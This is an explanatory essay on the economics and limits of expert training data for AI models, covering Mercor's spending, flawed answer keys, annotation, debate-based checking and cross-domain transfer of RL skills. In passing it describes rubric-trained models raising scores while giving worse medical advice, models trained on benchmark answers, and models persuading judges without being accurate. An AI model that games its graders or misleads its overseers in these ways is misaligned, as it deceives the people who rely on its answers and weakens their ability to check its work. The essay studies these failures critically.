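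Hiss and colleagues then tried the method on a version of the model that had already been post-trained. That version scored 84.3% at the start, and none of the rankings raised its score by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. It is closer to what a leading developer would train, so for now solved tasks look like a poor replacement for new ones.

The better results with the larger judge suggest another use for experts. If a model finds clause 14 in all eight of its memos, a lawyer could still rank the memos by how well they advise the client. Her rankings would provide preference data from an old practice task, so she wouldn't need to invent a new case. Hiss and colleagues didn't test human rankings, and their experiments involved only sums and school problems, so it isn't clear how much a model would learn from hers.

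### What spending can and can't show

Developers keep buying expert data in growing amounts. This may mean that the data still helps, but it may also mean that each improvement has become more expensive. A hypothetical example shows how the same spending can fit both explanations.

| | Last year | This year, steady returns | This year, falling returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of expert work | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
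| Pay per hour | $100 | $150 | $150 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Improvement | 10 points | 50 points | 10 points |
| Cost per point | $10,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |

If each point of improvement brings the developer $200,000 in sales, the data is worth buying in every column. Spending rises 7.5-fold this year whether the improvement is 50 points or 10. Rising spending shows that buyers expect the data to be worth its price, but it doesn't show how much improvement they get from each hour of data.

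In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang compared the combined estimated 2024 revenue of data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They estimate that the data cost about 3.1 times as much.

That ratio depends heavily on what they counted. They left out the cost of building data centres and of the research before a final training run, and the data companies' revenue may include work for other customers and for models not on the list. Barber and Denain compare broader budgets and find the opposite. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year, while projections put OpenAI's research computing at around $19 billion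 for 2026. The two firms differ in size, but not by nearly enough to reverse the comparison.

Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. The figure is probably an average of the companies' growth rates, which one very young company can easily distort. It can't describe total spending, because Mercor was too small to account for most of the growth. Mercor had reached an annual rate of about $100 million, while Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024.

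Their two case studies use an assumed price. They estimate that the 140,000 training examples behind MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, would have cost $14 million at $100 each, or 28 times the cost of the computing. But they don't know whether people wrote all the examples, and the developer may have got many of them for much less.

Mercor's accounts give a better idea of how much expert data developers buy. The Information reported from a financial document that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. According to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays the report, about 91% of this came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At $111 an hour, the contractors' share would buy about 3.7 million hours of work in six months.

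Demand is large and growing, but it comes from a small group of buyers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not returned by July, but the break had nothing to do with how much Meta's models were learning. Revenue figures can't show whether returns are falling, because they don't include how many hours of expert work each developer bought or how much its models improved.

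Pay is even harder to interpret. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's adverts offer doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. One doctor told Fast Company that his hourly rate matched his medical salary. A company has to pay roughly that much for a doctor's time, however much the doctor teaches the model. A rise in pay for the same speciality would be more informative, but it could still come from either more valuable data or a shortage of willing doctors.

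Two founders told Barber and Denain that a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. The developer's model learns no more from an exclusive environment, but rivals can't train on it, so part of the growth in spending may reflect competition between developers.

Computing power can also limit how much data a developer buys. If Anthropic had spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would have bought 500,000 to five million. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, training on them would have cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. A developer short of chips might therefore stop buying expert tasks even though more of them would improve its model.

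Mercor forecasts that the big AI developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, far less than now, as start-ups and other large companies buy more training and testing. The developers' share could fall because their need for experts levels off, but it could also fall while they spend more than they do now, if Mercor's total revenue grows more than about threefold.

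## Whether experts can still set tasks and check answers

Developers may keep paying experts even after models outperform them, because someone still has to choose the tasks and check the answers. An expert can lose one of these roles and keep the other. A mathematician may run out of problems that a model can't solve but still recognise a correct proof, or may have plenty of unsolved problems but no time to read the model's proofs.

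### Problems that were supposed to last

Mercor's contractors write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers, according to the Swedish publication Dagens PS. Writing such problems is getting harder. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and sees the answer within half an hour. The Dagens PS article, which relies heavily on Fast Company's reporting, doesn't say how often this happens.

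When GPT-5 was among the leading models, Grechuk still had a method to teach them. In an interview that Surge AI published at the time, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all failed one of his problems because they tried to search for the answer with code instead of working out the underlying mathematics. When he gave GPT-5 the steps of the correct method, it got the answer. If a model now solves his problems without help, another worked solution from him probably adds little.

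Other mathematicians have had similar surprises. Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań spent about 20 years developing a problem with a 13-page solution, which he contributed to FrontierMath. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reports that GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts in March 2026. In January, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt had judged current models to be roughly at the level of contest problems. Alberto (2026) points out in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this assessment was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

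Naskręcki's problem no longer defeats every model, but it may have become more useful for training. If the true success rate is about one in 11, a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly contain a success for RL to reinforce. (One success in 11 attempts is also compatible with a rate below 1% or as high as 40%.)

Replacing such problems takes much longer than solving them. OpenAI's October release solved 16 problems that Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked on for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. Mathematicians built up that stock of hard problems over whole careers. Mathematics is an extreme case, though, and an architect can still use last month's work to set a task that models fail.

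### What a harder task costs

Barton points out that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, because the experts keep making them harder until models fail. Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, but one that takes five experts 30 hours each would cost $16,650 at Mercor's average of $111 an hour, or $25,500 at the $170 an hour that PYMNTS reports for physicists. The $2,400 in computing power that Mechanize estimates per task would then be a small part of the total.

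A task that five experts can build is still within the profession's ability, but Barton expects tests to move towards work that was once impossible or too expensive for people to do. He adds that finding such tasks is itself a challenge.

A hard task can be easy to set if the person who sets it doesn't have to know the answer. In spring 2026 a 23-year-old without mathematical training gave ChatGPT an old Erdős problem, and it produced a proof in 80 minutes, according to Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, confirmed the result. The amateur only had to copy out the question, but checking the proof took scarce expertise.

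Mathematicians have published lists of open problems for over a century, but lawyers have nothing quite like them. A developer therefore still needs a lawyer to decide which risks a due-diligence task should contain. The lawyer could set a case without solving it, but then there would be no answer key, and someone would have to judge every memo on its merits.

### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always make the final answer wrong, so the original version didn't necessarily mark 42% of correct solutions as failures.

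In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed to solve. But even if all the others were sound, at least 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

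The problems that models fail are a sensible place to look for wrong answer keys. If a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, it fails every problem whose key is wrong. On a test where 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model therefore scores 90%.

| Model's true accuracy | Score on the test | Share of failures that fall on problems with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
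| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

As the model improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its apparent failures. A score well above 90% on this test would be suspicious, since the easiest way to get one is to have trained on the key. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems.

Wrong answer keys do more damage in training. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in seven of eight attempts, and its one wrong answer matches the wrong key. Under GRPO, the RL method that compares attempts within a group, the wrong answer gets +2.65 and each correct answer gets −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces the error. If all eight attempts are correct, the key marks them all wrong and the model learns nothing, which only wastes computing power.

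If a developer discards the problems its model always solves and keeps the ones it usually fails, it will also accidentally increase the share of wrong answer keys in the set. Experts may then be most useful rechecking old problems instead of writing new ones.

Some of the errors probably come from how companies organise the work. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says her client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, which feeds a model's judgement back into training under an expert's name. Neither report gives an error rate. A developer could reduce both problems by paying for more time and better checking, so they aren't evidence that experts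 can no longer judge the answers.

### Models as annotators

Replacing the experts with models would be much cheaper, but Tseng, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (August 2025) that models weren't ready. They gave six models written guidelines and 1,000 multiple-choice labelling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time, and asking them to reason step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which were built to reason at length, did only marginally better in most comparisons.

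The averages combine very different results. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts' labels on 86.5% of examples in one legal dataset but only 47% in another. Even at the time, a developer could perhaps have used it to produce labels like those in the first dataset.

All six models are now far out of date. The comparison also makes experts look perfect, because the answer key was the labels they had agreed on, and Tseng and colleagues didn't ask new experts to do the same tasks. Experts working alone often disagree, as GDPval's graders did. If a new expert had matched 75% of the labels, the best of the four models would have been about six points behind that expert, not 31.

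In September 2026, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested a way to combine the two. Their experts were studying transcripts of tutoring sessions and needed a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what a tutor is doing in each remark. Two experts had drafted one quickly and then met every week for six months to improve it. He and colleagues went back to the first draft and had six models from different developers apply it to 6,595 remarks. They measured how much the models disagreed about each remark as

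D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n)

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum covers all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is zero if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and one if they choose six different labels.

Experts then labelled some of the disputed remarks and explained their reasons, and a model used the explanations to rewrite the draft codebook. Models applying the new version matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they applied the codebook that had taken six months. The extra work took the experts a few hours, but they already knew the task, so that may not include the time they spent learning it.

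This result is compatible with the one from 2025. The experts' labels were still the standard, and models using the better codebook still got about a third of them wrong. He and colleagues also tried two automatic methods of improving the instructions without expert labels, and both did worse than the first draft. The method still needed experts, but much less of their time.

In another version, experts did not see the transcripts and instead answered general questions about how to resolve the models' disagreements. The best result was 60.5%. The experts' judgement seems to have been more useful when they had a real case in front of them, as one would expect if much of their knowledge is tacit.

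The method misses any mistake that all six models make, because D is then zero and no expert sees the remark. A developer using the method should probably also send experts a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

### Judging work above one's own level

The tutoring experts could recognise the right label when they saw it. Checking is harder when a model produces work that its readers couldn't have produced and can't easily follow. Researchers hope other models can help people check such work by criticising or debating it.

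A critic searches for flaws and points to the evidence. The due-diligence lawyer can't reread two thousand documents, but she can open the three that the critic says the memo gets wrong. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's reasoning. One might argue that the customer can leave when the company changes hands, and the other that a later amendment removed this right. The lawyer then only has to read the amendment. The idea is that the side defending a false answer will eventually have to rely on a specific false claim, which the judge can check even if she couldn't have settled the whole question alone.

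Some mathematicians already use AI models to critique arguments. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, partly because their errors aren't independent.

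Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra critics. Suppose each of three models misses 30% of serious mistakes. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same mistake only about 3% of the time. But if 20% of mistakes are of a kind none of them can detect, together they will miss at least 20%, and adding similar models won't bring the rate below that.

In an experiment similar to a debate, Tseng and colleagues had three models label the same item, read one another's reasons and label it again, for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose on all five datasets. Fewer than ten items remained in dispute at the end, so nearly all the groups' final errors were unanimous. The groups still got some items wrong when one member had started with the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when it was wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often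 but not always for the better.

No person judged these discussions, so they test only whether models can correct one another. A human judge adds a risk, because a model can be persuasive without being accurate, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. A lawyer judging a debate therefore needs to check the disputed clause herself. If she goes by her overall impression, she could do worse than a lawyer who read only the memo.

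### Where a proof or test can settle the matter

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. The conjecture concerns certain formulas that move points in space. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the formulas never send two different points to the same place. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points end up in the same place (Fortune, 2026). Checking this takes only calculation. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem, told Fortune that anyone can confirm the answer, but mathematicians also want to know why it works.

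Long proofs need software such as Lean to check them. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October were among those without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). This is consistent with Lean catching mistakes that people miss, but the same sign error led to all three withdrawals, so they count as one case. Mowshowitz also argues that checking work isn't always easier than producing it.

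The Riemann proof shows how different checking a proof can be from understanding it. Another Anthropic researcher has reportedly cut its 17 million lines of Lean code to 300,000, and mathematicians on Tao's blog have started turning it into a text that people can read. At 100 lines an hour, a generous speed assumed for illustration, one person would need 3,000 hours to read even the short version. Леви writes in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that by 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs. Experts in these fields no longer have to check every step, but they still have to make sure the computer has proved the right statement.

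Software falls in between. A program can run a test in seconds, but a person usually decides what the test should require, and the SWE-bench audit shows how often people get that wrong. Better models won't fix a test that rejects correct work. Someone who understands what the software is for has to recognize the problem, perhaps after a model points it out.

### Where experts are the standard

There is no comparable test for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) points out. Experts' rubrics have to take its place. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) describes how Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, grades medical answers for Mercor. Mercor's experts consult others in their field before writing their rubrics. Chiao says models sometimes give answers she wouldn't have thought of, and that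 at other times she steps in because an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

On a measure like this, a model that is more accurate than the expert can score lower than one that copies the expert's answers. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 95% correctly, with unrelated errors. They agree on 86% of questions, so the model scores 86% against the doctor's answers. A model that copied all the doctor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

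Later results can correct some of these judgements. If the doctor says a child's cough doesn't need treatment and the child develops pneumonia, the hospital's records will show it. But no result can fully settle whether an answer was alarmist, because that depends on how much worry is worth causing to avoid a small risk. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about this, and a model's greater medical knowledge isn't enough reason to let it decide for them.

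Experts may still have less and less of this work to do. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, said the model learned so quickly from her corrections that within a few weeks it needed her expertise less, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*. An expert becomes useful again when a new kind of case appears or the standard changes. If a court starts reading change-of-control clauses differently, the lawyer's old rubric will reward bad advice. A model could draft a new rubric from the judgment, but a law firm would probably still want one of its own lawyers to approve it.

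## Whether trained skills carry over to untrained work

The number of experts developers would need to cover every occupation depends mostly on how much training a model on one task improves its performance on others. If skills carry over easily, developers can leave many gaps in their data, because models will learn the missing work from training on other tasks. If they don't, each field needs its own experts, as Patel argues.

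A trained skill can carry over to new tasks in the same field, to other fields, or from short tasks to long ones. A model trained on 500 due-diligence folders may handle a folder from an unfamiliar company well. That training may or may not help it reconcile a company's accounts. A model that writes a good one-day memo may be unable to run a six-month acquisition.

### New tasks in the same field

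Training on one kind of task usually helps a model with unseen tasks of the same kind. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, the model Mercor used in its own experiment, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer-parts shop. Experts wrote the grading criteria, and a language model applied them. After one pass through the tasks, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 unseen tasks, up from 25.4% before training. Claude Opus 4.5 met every criterion on 33.5%.

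The unseen tasks came from the same shop, with the same tools and records, so some of what the model learned may be the shop's quirks, such as a search that returns at most ten orders without warning that there are more. A separate test of customer service at a different retailer gives a better idea of how the model would do for a new employer. The model's score on that test rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

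Skills learned only by imitation may carry over less well to new settings. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that agents scored lower in environments that differed from those in training, such as ones with different tools. Agents that had also learned from their own attempts recovered a substantial part of the loss.

Training can also carry over badly within a single field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small version of Qwen3 that was trained using RL with medical rubrics and then tested on health conversations. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those in its training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria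 for the case, one of which was that the referral not get buried in a long answer.

Much of the damage came from adding up points, because partial credit lets a model make up for missing an emergency by mentioning rest, fluids and other easy things. The researchers then grouped the requirements, gave credit only when an answer met a whole group, and added conditions that would void the credit. Training on this version brought the physicians' score to 36.8, better than before but well below the untrained model's. AI judges applied all these criteria, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

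### From mathematics to other fields

Cheng and colleagues trained two models with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and then tested them on other work. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
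| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen got better at planning and science questions and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Scores on the healthcare exams, the closest of these tests to professional knowledge, barely changed. Before this training, Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, but this version of Qwen hadn't. Gemma also gained little even in mathematics, so it had less improvement to carry over.

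Some of the losses have little to do with knowledge. One tool-use task asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen sent one correct database request. The trained Qwen sent the same request, but then made up further exchanges and repeated the request, and the grader marked its response wrong.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which RL changes how often a model chooses each method of solving a problem. Training favours the methods that work on the most relevant practice problems. In an idealised case where only the choice of method matters, the success rate on a new task becomes

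s = w / f

where f is the share of the original model's attempts that used any favoured method, and w is the share that used a favoured method that also works on the new task.

Suppose someone asks when a lease ends. The original model calculates from the start date in 50% of attempts, looks for an amendment in 30% and guesses in 20%. Only the amendment has the right answer, so the model succeeds 30% of the time. If training favours both calculating and looking things up, and the model stops guessing, success rises to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If training favours calculating alone, and the model always calculates, success falls to zero, even though its knowledge of amendments is intact.

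Qwen's attempts fit this explanation reasonably well. On 240 questions, it used an average of 3.24 different methods per question before training and 2.66 after. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those methods may have been new or just rare, so this doesn't settle the dispute over what RL adds to a base model.

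An earlier study, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found less carryover to professional fields. It compared 18 openly available models with their pre-RL versions. On average, models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments, which make it easier to isolate the effect of the training field. They trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or other subjects, and none improved significantly outside its own field. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. When they repeated the mathematics training on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so training on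 mathematics doesn't always lower performance in other fields.

Their evidence on professional work is weaker than it looks. One model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the model probably had trouble giving answers in the expected form in both cases. We therefore can't learn much from these scores about whether financial training damaged the model's medical knowledge.

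Studies disagree about whether training on mathematics improves coding, even though the two seem closely related. Hu and colleagues found that it did, while *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. The starting model and the format of the answers seem to matter as much as the subject.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained with RL in other fields, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained on those tasks. The researchers think the models had already learned a lot about mathematics, code and science in pre-training, and that RL in almost any field helped them use this knowledge. If so, skills carry over least to work that the web covers poorly, which is also where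 developers are most likely to lack data. Training on all the fields together worked about as well as training on each one separately, and sometimes better.

Training can carry over something other than the skill a model practised. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a small model that was trained on games and remained poor at them but got better at algebra. It had probably learned something more general, such as keeping track of constraints or presenting an answer properly.

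### From office work to software

Surge AI ran a closer test of whether training data from one occupation helps with another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5 on 363 long office tasks, such as working with spreadsheets, planning schedules and searching for documents. None involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

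The trained model also worked differently. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, compared with 38% before training, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as the original model. In one task, both versions had to reorganise part of a chat program. The original checked that its new functions were available but left other parts of the program calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and fixed them. A lawyer who changes a definition in a contract similarly has to check every clause that uses it.

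Ritchie and colleagues closely examined the 77 software tasks that only the trained model solved. Its total rose by only about 42, so it must also have failed roughly 35 tasks that the original had solved, or nearly a quarter of the original's successes. Their case studies leave these out. (The counts are approximate. For the office tasks, they list 12 new successes, but the trained model's score comes to only 11 successes in total.)

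The experts' tasks may also account for less of the improvement than the title implies. The original model rarely finished such long tasks, so before RL it learned from 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model. It could have picked up the habit of testing from Kimi. Surge AI, which sells this kind of data, reports a single training run and no comparison with an equal number of software tasks.

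Mehta and colleagues used rubrics to train a model on customer support, and the model also improved at work outside customer support. Its success rate on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks ranging from managing servers to marking coursework, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. After training, it solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from ten. This study also comes from Surge AI and tested only one model.

Two studies of rubric training found gains in medicine. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that three models trained on general chat improved on 1,000 difficult health conversations, which an AI judge scored using physicians' criteria. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found gains on medical and computer-science questions, though these subjects made up less than 1% of the training data. But every RL method in that study improved the scores, including those that made no special use of rubrics,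 so the experts' criteria can't explain all of the gains.

Skill at prediction can carry over too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. After this training, its score for predicting what happens in software projects rose from 52.0 to 63.5, and its score for search tools rose from 20.2 to 32.0. This mildly supports Patel's idea that models could practise in simulations they build themselves, although a model can predict an error message without knowing how to fix the error.

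Like Mercor's experiment, these studies suggest that working habits carry over more easily than professional knowledge. A developer could then need fewer experts in each field, since accountants wouldn't have to teach a model to check its work if lawyers already had. But checking helps only if the model has the knowledge to spot errors. Learning to test code carefully won't teach a model that a buyer should get the customer's consent before closing.

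### From short tasks to long ones

AI developers are betting that training AI on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general ability to work through long, unclear problems. To show how general that ability would have to be, Dwarkesh Patel asks whether such an AI, given $100 million in 2002, could have built SpaceX. He has doubts but considers it an open question. Amodei has remarked that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that the same may be true of tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was explaining how models handle long stretches of text, which is only part of handling a long project.

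Short tasks could help simply by making each step more reliable. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, assuming errors are independent and any error fails the task. At 99.5% reliability, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can handle, without any training on long tasks.

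Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that current agents work roughly this way. OpenAI says it trained its Deep Research agent on tasks that involved browsing and programming, with the same RL methods it used for o1. Lambert infers that RL made the individual steps more reliable, and that the long reports come from prompting the model well and letting it run for longer. He doubts that RL on whole projects will work as easily, because the model would have to learn from a single result after millions of tokens of work.

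The formula leaves out steps that occur only in long projects. A lawyer running an acquisition may realise in month four that the plan from month one no longer makes sense, and no collection of one-day memos would give a model practice at noticing this. Workers also notice and fix many of their errors, so long tasks can be easier than the formula implies. None of the RL studies described here trained one model on short tasks and another on long tasks, then compared the two on long tasks.

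The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to fail often.

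The rise shows that models can do much longer tasks, but not whether they learned to by training on short ones, because developers may have trained them on longer tasks over the same period. Surge AI's office tasks, for example, typically take 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of its own research work as showing that the length of real research tasks its models complete 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. METR's figure is 16 hours, partly because it uses a 50% success rate. If errors occur at a constant rate, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32, and five hours is still about 20 times as long as 15 minutes.

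Much of the remaining difference between the two figures probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear goals and easily checked results, while real research tends to depend on a company's own code, unfinished plans and what colleagues have already tried. The figures also describe different companies' models, so both can be correct. Neither measures how long an AI can work without help in general.

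OpenAI's line stayed flat during those seven months. It should have risen if progress on tidy tasks carried over fully to real research, so the flat line is some evidence against easy transfer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

### Research judgement

Real research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Forethought says developers have little data for this skill. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested it by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

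This result is consistent with practice at programming doing little for research judgement. But two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. The study also doesn't show how much better the agents would have done after training on research decisions.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes one way to provide such training without hiring many researchers. A language model reads published papers and extracts each one's research goal and a rubric for judging plans to reach it. A second model practises writing plans, and a copy of this second model grades them with the rubric, which the planner can't see.

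Experts in machine learning judged that the training improved the plans. In medicine and other sciences, a panel of AI models scored the plans, and training in one field also raised scores in others. The machine learning result is more convincing, because the panel may have rewarded plans that merely look thorough, as happened with the medical rubrics.

Even there, the experts judged plans that nobody had carried out. The model also received the research goal, so it didn't have to decide whether the goal was worth pursuing. Published papers are a poor guide to that decision, because researchers rarely publish the ideas they abandoned. AI developers have better material in their own records of failed experiments. A developer could hide the results of past experiments, ask a model to rank the proposals, and reward it for favouring those that worked. This would train the model on outcomes, though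 only for ideas that somebody had thought promising enough to try.

### Withholding a whole occupation

The most direct test would keep one occupation out of paid training entirely and measure how well a model does its work as training on other occupations grows. Court clerks would be a good choice, since public tests barely cover their work. The developer would also have to leave out closely related occupations, such as legal secretaries, or the model could learn much of the job from them. It couldn't remove everything about courts from pre-training, but it wouldn't need to, because the test is meant to show whether a developer that already has the web must also hire court clerks.

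The developer would then compare this model with a copy trained on clerks' own tasks. A simple measure of how much carried over is

T = (score after training elsewhere − starting score) / (score after training on the occupation − starting score)

T is one if training on other work helps as much as training on the occupation's own data, zero if it doesn't help, and negative if it makes performance worse.

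Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems, so their results allow a rough version of this calculation for code. On LiveCodeBench, training on mathematics alone raised the score by 5.9 points and training on the mixture raised it by 7.3, so T is about 0.8. On CodeContests the gains were 2.6 and 9.2 points, so T is about 0.3. The CodeContests problems came from the same collection as the coding problems used in training, which may have helped the copy trained on the mixture. A developer who used only one of these tests could easily misjudge whether it needed programmers.

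In Surge AI's office experiment, the model gained 5.8 points on software without software training. Nobody knows how much an equal number of software tasks would have added, so we can't tell how close office training came to matching software training. If the software tasks would have added six points, office training achieved nearly the same gain, but if they would have added 30, it achieved only about a fifth of that, and developers still need programmers for training data.

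The choice of occupation matters too, because if a developer withheld one that RL can hardly teach, the denominator would be close to zero and T would be meaningless. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) could help with this choice. It uses an AI model to rate 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations by how feasible RL would be, and tasks that need substantial physical work score zero. Withholding several occupations would also guard against picking an unusual one.

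To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the developer could keep the total at 30,000 tasks and spread them over more occupations. The values of T below are invented.

| Other occupations in training | Tasks from each | T if variety helps | T if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

If T climbed to 0.8, clerks' data would add only the last fifth of the possible improvement, and developers could reasonably choose not to collect data from many small occupations. If T stayed near 0.25, they would have to hire clerks. Working clerks should judge the results without knowing which model produced them, since a rubric score can rise while the answers get worse. Some test cases should last for weeks, because a model might learn to file a motion from other office work but still lose track of a case that runs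 for months.

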